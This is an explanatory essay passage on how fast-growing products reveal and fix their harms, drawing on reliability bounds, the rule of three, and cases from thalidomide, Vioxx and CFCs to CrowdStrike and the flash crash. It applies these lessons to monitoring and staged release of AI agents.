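A program that began with 100 faults will therefore have at most about 37 failures per million runs after its first million runs, and at most about four per million after ten million. Calculating these limits requires an estimate of how many faults there are, but not of how often each one occurs.

The bound held fairly well against real data. In one experiment with 31 known faults, the program usually ran for longer between failures than the bound required. The one result far below the bound came from a correction that had introduced a new fault. Telephone exchanges in ordinary service were sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the bound required, but their reliability dropped when engineers installed exchanges at new sites, apparently because different patterns of use activated different faults. Agents may also become less reliable when people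 give them new kinds of work.

The bound limits failures per run. To find incidents per year, one must multiply it by the number of runs per year. If total exposure grows exponentially at a rate $g$ per year, the year's runs are $gT$, and so

$$\text{incidents per year} \le gT \times \frac{N}{eT} = \frac{gN}{e}$$

$T$ cancels out, leaving a constant. Each run can become steadily safer while the upper limit on yearly incidents stays the same, because growth in use offsets the falling failure rate. With 100 faults and a doubling time of six months ($g \approx 1.39$), the limit is about 51 incidents a year. If use grew as slowly as airline traffic, the same 100 faults would cause fewer than one incident a year.

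The number of incidents can fall even when its upper limit is constant. A program with 100 faults that each fail once can have only 100 incidents in total, so it could not have 51 every year. But incidents can stay level for a long time if the faults range from common to very rare. Bishop and Bloomfield consider faults whose failure rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over several powers of ten. If 100 faults cover five powers of ten in this way, and use doubles every six months, the program will have about 12 incidents a year for roughly eight years. During those years the failure rate per run falls by a factor of about 100,000. Both measures are needed to see that each run has become safer while just as many incidents happen as before.

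### What delay does to the bound

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that programmers correct every fault immediately, which AI companies cannot do. They also consider faults that are hard to diagnose and can be fixed only after $d$ failures. The bound then becomes $Nd/(eT)$, which *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) also gives.

A feedback lag has the same effect as poor diagnosis. If every fix arrives a time $L$ after the first failure, only faults that had already failed before the lag began can be gone. Exposure at that earlier point was smaller by a factor of $2^{L/D}$, and the limit on the failure rate is higher by the same factor:

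$$\text{failure rate} \le \frac{N \, 2^{L/D}}{eT}$$

The factor $2^{L/D}$ is also the expected number of failures in the repeat formula, counting the first. In the example with 100 faults and a six-month doubling time, an 81-day lag raises the limit from 51 to about 69 incidents a year, and a one-year lag to about 204. A developer can lower the limit by shipping fewer faults, correcting them faster or letting use grow more slowly. Only the first does not depend on learning from incidents.

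Two other assumptions matter for AI. The first is that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. This is questionable when developers retrain a model, because retraining can change its behaviour in unrelated tasks. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a fault introduced by a bad correction matters little in the end, because further use will expose it too. But this takes time, and some developers may retrain again before the fault is exposed.

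The second assumption is that people keep using the program for the same things. When they start using it for something new, failures may increase sharply, then decline as people uncover the faults that affect the new use. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to hold again once people have explored all the main uses. They considered their assumptions most suitable for simple, mass-produced software, which is very different from an AI agent that people keep finding new uses for.

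The bound can also be too pessimistic. If failure rates span five powers of ten, the worst case is about four times the best case. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic bound from earlier evidence about how failure rates typically vary. An AI developer would still need to estimate the number of faults, and it is not obvious what counts as one fault in a model whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

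### How much does a clean record prove?

If a system has had no incidents, a company may be tempted to conclude that it is safe. The *rule of three* shows how far the evidence goes. If a failure has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The rule follows from asking how large the chance $p$ could be if a clean record still had a 5% probability:

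$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons, who may take a complication rate of zero too seriously. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can exclude a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%. The paper advises using the rule only for more than 30 cases.

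The same reasoning shows how hard it is to prove that self-driving cars are safe by driving them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, asked how many miles this would take. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

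AI companies can collect trials much faster. An agent service with a million runs a day would pass 275 million runs in nine months. But tests before release usually include far fewer runs. If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a certain failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or 300 incidents a day at a million runs. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that someone would notice the failure if it occurred.

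Even a long record without incidents gives limited assurance when use is growing. Suppose people have used a system $n$ times without an incident. In the next doubling time they will use it another $n$ times, and a chance of $3/n$ per use would produce three incidents on average. This is true however large $n$ becomes. Those incidents would be spread over 33 years for an airline industry growing at today's rate, but over only six months for an AI service that doubles every six months.

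### What happens when a new model replaces the old one

All of these calculations become less reliable when the system changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time a model stays at the top of its capabilities index is about seven weeks. Companies may offer a model for much longer after it loses first place, but many users will want the newer one, and the old model's record covers only part of what they need to know about the new one.

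Engineers have long used an old machine's record to judge its successor. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues discuss why this is harder with software, and propose a cautious statistical method for using an old system's failure history to assess a new one. To see why caution makes sense, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a new model is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. After a billion clean runs of the old model, they may be convinced that it was very safe, but they still have a 10% doubt that the new model is as reliable, and only evidence about the new model can reduce that doubt.

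Frequent replacement matters less for common failures. At a million runs a day, a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will occur about 100 times on the first day, and developers who notice it can start on a fix at once. Such failures are also likely to appear in reasonably large tests before release.

Rare failures are harder to learn from. In seven weeks at a million runs a day, a model completes 49 million runs. If none of them produces a particular failure, its rate could still be as high as about one in 16 million runs, by the rule of three. A failure that happens once in 100 million runs would probably not appear in those seven weeks. If the next model has the same weakness, the first incident may happen there, and the second in the model after that. Investigators would have to recognise that incidents in two models have the same cause, and developers would have to make sure the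 fix carries over to the next model.

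## What happened when products spread before their harms could be seen?

Airliner crashes are obvious, but other products have done harm that nobody could see for years, or that people saw and misunderstood, while use kept growing. Thalidomide, Vioxx, CFCs, steam boilers and large nuclear reactors are among the best-documented cases. The learning loop was slow at a different step in each.

### Thalidomide

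The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in late 1957. The usual sleeping pills, barbiturates, could kill in an overdose, but animals survived large doses of thalidomide. Sellers in Britain used this apparent lack of toxicity to recommend the drug to pregnant women, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that the drug reached 46 countries and that advertisements called it completely safe. Doctors handed out free samples, so nobody will ever know how many women took it.

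*Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* explains that thalidomide stops an embryo's arms and legs from forming properly if the mother takes it between about day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy. The damage stays hidden until birth, nearly eight months later. If use doubles every eight months, half of all the women who have ever taken the drug in those two weeks took it in the last eight months and are still pregnant. Even if doctors recognised every affected newborn at once, they would see only half of the harm already done.

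The short window also made the drug look safe, because many pregnant women took it at other times and had healthy children. Doctors noticed the harm because babies were born with hands attached directly to their shoulders, a malformation called phocomelia that was so rare few doctors had ever seen it. They suspected heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation before Widukind Lenz, a German physician and geneticist, linked the malformations to the drug in November 1961. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that month, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September. Thalidomide had by then harmed some 10,000 children, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

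Warnings had appeared earlier. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case of phocomelia after exposure to thalidomide to 1956, before the drug went on general sale, and reports of malformed newborns appeared from 1959. Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, described a different harm in the *British Medical Journal* at the end of 1960. Patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years complained of tingling and numbness, first in the feet and then in the hands.

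Florence's letter mattered most in the United States, where thalidomide was not yet on sale. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company had applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. The law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete. After reading the letter, she asked about nerve damage, and then whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. *Thalidomide-Revisited* says the FDA did not approve thalidomide because of the nerve damage, and notes that researchers had confirmed the drug's safety only in rodents.

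Merrell withdrew its thalidomide application in March 1962. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States. These occurred because some women had taken the drug abroad, and because Merrell had legally given doctors more than two million tablets for "investigational" use.

Kelsey held the drug back because of a milder harm and missing evidence, not because she foresaw the malformations. Doctors in Germany and Australia discovered those in the 14 months after Merrell applied, so the United States learned from other countries' exposure. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required explicit FDA approval before a drug could be sold, and proof that it works. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients and had brought little benefit.

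### Vioxx

Vioxx passed the kind of review that thalidomide never had in Europe. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a painkiller that would be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Its maker, Merck, had tested it in trials that largely left out people with heart or kidney disease, who were common among likely users. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8% of older people in Western Australia who received arthritis medicines in 2000 also received medicines for cardiovascular disease.

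The first clear signal came from Merck's VIGOR trial, which had results by March 2000. It gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, but *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. If the two drugs had carried the same risk, a split at least this unfavourable to Vioxx would occur by chance in about two of every thousand trials.

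The dispute was about what caused the difference. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so either Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators favoured the second explanation, thinking naproxen might protect the heart as aspirin does. To explain the whole observed difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 78% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were only 22 heart attacks, so the true rate on Vioxx could have been as low as about 1.5 times the rate on naproxen, and protection as strong as aspirin's might just account for that. The trial alone could not settle the question, but Merck and the FDA could have restricted Vioxx's use as a precaution until another trial did.

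Instead the drug stayed on the market for another four and a half years. The FDA's advisers first met to discuss the problem almost two years after approval, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, and a warning appeared on the label in April 2002. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that quarterly use recorded in a network of European health databases was about five times as high in early 2004 as the average for 2000.

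More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004. The withdrawal followed a trial called APPROVe, which compared the drug with a placebo in people who had had bowel growths removed. There were 19 non-fatal heart attacks in the Vioxx group and six in the placebo group, which was almost the same size. A placebo cannot protect the heart, so the earlier explanation, that naproxen was protecting the patients who took it, could not account for this difference.

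Few doctors could have noticed the harm in their own practice. Phocomelia was so rare that a handful of cases was enough to make doctors look for a cause, but a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis does not seem unusual. To detect an increase in a common illness, researchers have to compare many users of the drug with similar people who do not take it.

Researchers disagree about how early such a comparison could have worked. The European databases showed a strong association by the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found that the association in British records became statistically significant only after the drug had been on the market for three years. The estimated increase in risk was 48% after two years and 46% after three, but by the third year there were enough users to make chance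 an unlikely explanation. More people therefore had to take a harmful drug before the harm could be detected in the records. Both studies also looked back at a known problem, whereas a watchdog in 2000 would have had to distinguish this signal from false alarms about thousands of other combinations of drug and illness.

In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues published an estimate in *The Lancet* of the harm Vioxx had done. They studied 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease among members of a Californian health plan. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that people on Vioxx had 1.59 times the odds of serious heart disease of people on celecoxib, a similar drug, and 3.58 times the odds at high doses. Naproxen showed no sign of protecting against heart disease. Graham and his colleagues then applied the increases in risk found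 in trials to prescriptions across the United States, and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases. This assumes that ordinary users faced the same relative increase in risk as people in the trials, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than either end of the range. The estimate often circulates in other forms, such as the "up to 120,000" events in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

Merck's handling of the evidence made it harder to interpret. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, Merck wrote the first draft of a report on another Vioxx trial, and the published version left out some patients' deaths. The report's lead author said he had relied on the heart data Merck gave him.

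In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that looks for harm in health records instead of waiting for doctors to report it. The FDA launched that system, Sentinel, in 2008. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run a standard analysis when the FDA asks a question, and send back only the totals. Sentinel counts everyone who took a drug as well as everyone who fell ill, so the FDA can calculate how often users fall ill, which it can't do from voluntary reports alone. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) used another form of population-wide surveillance to link Vioxx to heart attacks. Such methods shorten the time it takes to detect harm. With Vioxx, however, the FDA had a good signal within ten months of approval and still had to decide what it meant.

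### CFCs

Refrigerators of the 1920s used toxic gases, and leaks killed people in their homes. In response, American manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930. CFCs made refrigerators much safer because they don't burn and a small leak doesn't poison people who breathe it. Companies later put them in air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where they go. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

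$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. By then, factories were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

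Molina and Rowland had identified the cause before anyone had observed the harm. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but growth in other uses offset much of the reduction. Producers pointed out that the damage was still only a prediction. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but software had marked them as possible errors.

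Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Results from the decisive research flights over Antarctica came out only afterwards. The theory had prepared governments to act on the observation, but it had badly underestimated the danger. It had led scientists to expect a gradual loss of ozone over decades because it left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter.

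The original protocol only halved CFC production. Later amendments ended nearly all of it in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. But CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so half of any given amount is still in the air after about 70 years. Old refrigerators and foams also continue to leak CFCs. The World Meteorological Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. That would be 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and 79 years after the original protocol.

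### Steam boilers

Steamboats reached the rivers of the American interior in 1811, and boilers were exploding by 1816. Although the explosions were highly visible, effective federal regulation began only in 1852. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1994) writes that engineers learned to make steam engines more powerful well before they understood why boilers burst. She uses this history to argue that people should not put computers in control of dangerous devices faster than they learn to do it safely.

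In 1824 Congress considered banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the proposal died partly because members had almost no information about engines or boilers. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to study boilers. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into hydrogen, which then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

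The lesson then took years to reach the people who needed it. The Institute had only 500 separate copies of its report printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). The government circulated long extracts in an 1849 report with a print run of 10,000.

The first safety law, in 1838, achieved little. It required inspections but did not say what inspectors should check, and boat owners paid the inspectors' fees. The 1852 law set up a federal inspection service. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which could expose a weak boiler without an explosion. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case, because crews tampered with valves to get more power.

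Langlois and colleagues' draft paper uses estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. Multiplying their accident rates by these distances gives the number of explosions:

| Year | Person-miles travelled (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.080 | 4 |
| 1838 | 594 | 0.024 | 14 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 0.008 | 16 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.002 | 6 |

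Between 1825 and 1852 steamboat travel became about ten times safer per mile, but people travelled 40 times as far, so the number of explosions quadrupled. Langlois and colleagues conclude that safety was improving long before effective regulation, as boilermakers and crews learned from experience. One improvement was a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened.

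The number of explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to project accident rates without the law. Those rates imply about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. Better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time, so the law may not account for the whole difference. But the reduction was abrupt, and their statistical tests place it close to 1852.

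The steamboat law did not cover boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in 1881, reports 170 explosions in the United States the year before that killed 259 people. Only 15 were on boats or other floating equipment or in dry docks, while 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking mills. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first national boiler code in 1915, more than 60 years after Congress had shown on steamboats that inspection could work.

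### Large nuclear reactors

Most buyers of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, had to decide before any full-scale reactor was running, because the first ones took so long to build. The first American commercial plant, a 60-megawatt reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered Oyster Creek, a reactor roughly ten times as large, which began commercial operation in late 1969. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants by the time Oyster Creek opened. The industry had taken orders for 70,000 megawatts by the time the first full-scale plants came online.

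The reactors on order also became larger. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered two units of about 1,100 megawatts each for Browns Ferry in Alabama. No light-water reactor of even 300 megawatts was running in the United States at the time.

Early prices misled buyers about the cost of reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the first plants at a fixed price and lost heavily on them. When they stopped offering these contracts in 1966, utilities ordered another 44 plants within about 18 months and took on the risk of overruns themselves. Manufacturers had promised that experience would make reactors cheaper and cost estimates more accurate. In passages from their book *Light Water* (1978) quoted by the Texas Observer (1979), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian report that costs rose instead, and that estimates were as far off for reactors ordered in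 the early 1970s as for much earlier ones.

Their explanation is disputed. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a pro-nuclear commentary on the book, argues that much of the early optimism was technically justified and that outside market forces spoiled the economics. Gillespie and colleagues list inexperienced buyers, stricter safety rules and larger, more complex designs as likely reasons for the rising costs, but could not separate their effects. They confirm that utilities had very little information about costs or operation when they chose their reactors. Between 1963 and 1975, American utilities ordered every commercial reactor they would complete in the twentieth century, so even perfect lessons from the first decade of operation would have come after the last of these orders.

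Safety lessons came late for the same reason. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor had been running at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted. Regulators then required changes at plants already running or under construction, which cost more than changing a design on paper.

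### Comparing the delays

Some dates below are matters of judgement, especially those for accepted proof. The reactor row covers costs because they were the main harm Bupp and Derian studied.

| | Introduced | First signal | Accepted proof | Effective action | Spread by then | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1959 | 1961 | 1961–1962 | 46 countries | Detection |
| Vioxx | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 | Over 80 million users | Analysis |
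| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1985–1988 | 1987–2010 | About a million tonnes a year in 1987 | Detection, then removing the harm |
| Steamboat boilers | 1811 | 1816 | 1836–1849 | 1852 | 2 billion person-miles a year | Analysis and spread of the fix |
| Large reactors (costs) | 1963 | About 1969 | About 1975 | Orders dried up after 1975 | Over 200,000 megawatts ordered | Waiting for results |

In all five cases, someone had a warning years before anyone took effective action. Faster detection would have helped most with thalidomide and CFCs. With Vioxx and steam boilers, most of the delay came after people had noticed a problem, while they argued about its cause or failed to pass on what they knew. The companies selling the products often had the best information and the most to lose from a pessimistic reading of it.

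Exposure was also poorly counted or unknown. Nobody recorded who received thalidomide samples, and historians did not estimate steamboat travel until the 1970s.

A company can search its logs and correct a model on its own servers far faster than anyone could replace boilers or CFCs, so these delays do not carry over directly to AI. It is less obvious that computers will shorten an argument over what a signal means. An AI system that made a common problem, such as bad medical decisions, slightly more common would resemble Vioxx more than thalidomide. If use doubles every six months, it would double nine times during a dispute as long as the one over Vioxx, enough for about 500 repeats by the repeat formula.

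Five disasters cannot show how often fast-spreading products turn out badly, because people seldom write histories of products that caused no trouble. Mobile phones reached billions of people within about two decades, amid fears that they caused brain cancer. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no such link. Delaying phones until their long-term safety was certain would have deprived people of a very useful product for no apparent benefit.

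Following every product from a given period, including those that did well, gives a better estimate of how common late surprises are. Nicholas Downing and colleagues did this in *JAMA* in 2017 for the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Companies withdrew only three for safety reasons, but 71, about a third, had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. The first such action typically came about four years after approval. Important discoveries after release were therefore common even among medicines that had passed extensive testing, though disasters on the scale of Vioxx were rare. These figures leave out any harm that nobody has noticed yet.

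## How do software and financial markets learn when failures spread in minutes?

Software companies can send a correction to millions of computers within minutes, which no maker of boilers or drugs could do. But in several well-documented cases this did not make up for how fast the failure spread, because either the failure was over before anyone acted or the correction could not reach the machines that needed it.

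### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in total. Their earlier analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, one infection would grow to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because it had clogged the networks it was using.

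Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm that had to wait for a reply from each target, doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic disabled cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre, and airlines cancelled flights.

Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, because it was easy to recognise and used a channel that little else needed. But Moore and colleagues found that blocking relieved the congestion without limiting the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable computer. They concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. They pointed out that if Slammer had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the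 attack.

Yet David Litchfield, a security researcher, had found the flaw six months earlier, in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Many computer owners had not installed it. Some did not know they were running the software, because other companies had built a free version of it into their own products. Microsoft had also left some of its own computers unpatched.

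### Shared records and forced updates

The software industry already had a shared record of flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Since 1999 it has assigned numbers to publicly known flaws so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. The flaw behind Slammer had a CVE number months before the worm appeared. Owners could use the list to find out what to fix, but it could not force them to fix anything.

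Software makers have since moved towards updates that install automatically. Governments can also set deadlines for fixing flaws. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA began listing flaws that attackers were known to be using, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date, typically within weeks.

Shared records work when a flaw is specific enough for owners to check whether they have it, a fix exists, and owners or software makers install the fix before attackers can use the record to exploit the flaw. The ordinary software around an AI model, such as the program that lets an agent run commands or read email, meets these conditions about as well as SQL Server did.

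AI models themselves fit the CVE system of vulnerability records less well than conventional software does. A CVE entry can name the versions of a program that have a flaw and the version that fixes it. But a developer who has trained a model to refuse one wording of a harmful request cannot easily show that the weakness is gone, because another wording may still work. A shared record can still warn other developers to test for the same problem.

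### The CrowdStrike update

Updates that install themselves can also spread mistakes. The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, and sends it new descriptions of attackers' methods several times a day. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

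CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a detection feature introduced that February. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. In testing and in the first few updates, the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so Falcon did not need the missing value. An update on 19 July required it, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crash Windows. An automatic checker had approved the update because it was also built to handle 21 values. The five months without a crash were not evidence that the 21st field was safe, because no earlier update had used it.

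Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others already had the faulty file on disk. Part of Falcon loads early in startup to catch malicious programs that also start early. Many machines therefore loaded the file and crashed again before they could download a corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes these repeated crashes as "reboot loops". Technicians had to start many computers in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* puts the work at millions of hours.

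According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97% of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which was close to the normal level. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did crash was probably lower. The feedback lag, counted to 29 July, was nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw the update.

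### Staged release

Before the outage, CrowdStrike sent these updates to all customers at once. Adam Meyers, a senior executive, told Congress that the company now tests them like program code and releases them in stages, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. A small test group receives each update first, then progressively larger groups. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits and examines data from the computers, and can reverse the update if something goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed in July, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

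Delaying updates can also leave customers exposed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that customers can now delay or refuse updates, but Meyers warned that those who wait have older information about threats. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that the company still releases 10 to 12 updates a day. Even an hour's wait between stages would be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

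Staged release works if the failure appears in the first group before the company moves on to the next. The CrowdStrike fault would have met this condition, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. Thalidomide would have met it only if its makers had waited for the first group of pregnant women to give birth.

The first group must also be large enough to reveal rare failures. Suppose a new model handles 1% of an agent service's million daily runs for three days without a particular failure. By the rule of three, that failure could still occur about 100 times a day after full release.

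AI companies already stage some releases. Staging works well for models that a company hosts and for failures that are common and obvious, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It is much less effective against slow harms, such as users gradually losing a skill. It can also miss failures that arise only when many agents interact, because the first group may contain too few agents.

### Knight Capital

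Releasing software in stages helps little if nobody is using the part that has changed. Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares, began installing new code on its servers in stages on 27 July 2012. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The stages could not reveal the omission because orders for the new programme had not yet begun.

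The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders used the same signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that tracked how much of the order had been filled, without testing Power Peg again. When the market opened on 1 August, the server sent orders without stopping. Within 45 minutes Knight had made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million.

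Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. The SEC notes that Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, so the system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

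Knight had drawn too narrow a lesson from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed the system involved and added a check to its disaster recovery list. The SEC criticised the firm for not considering more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system. An automatic stop linked to a limit on the firm's total position could have halted trading on 1 August without anyone needing to find Power Peg.

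### The flash crash

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had used such a stop during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when trading became frantic.

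Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found from records of individual trades that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buyers almost disappeared. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

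The pause followed a simple rule about prices and orders, so nobody had to know why prices were falling. The full official findings came out on 30 September, almost five months later, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page from the CFTC, the American futures regulator. One crash cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since bargain hunters might have returned anyway. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, which gives buyers and sellers time to respond.

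The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The stock market had market-wide halts, but the crash triggered none of them, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Later that May, while still investigating the causes, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares, and the exchanges began a trial of these pauses in June.

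A badly designed trading halt can do harm. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after its regulator concluded that they had encouraged investors to sell before trading stopped. Choosing the length of a pause is also hard. Advisers to US regulators thought a five-second pause had worked well in the flash crash but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

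### Automatic stops for AI agents

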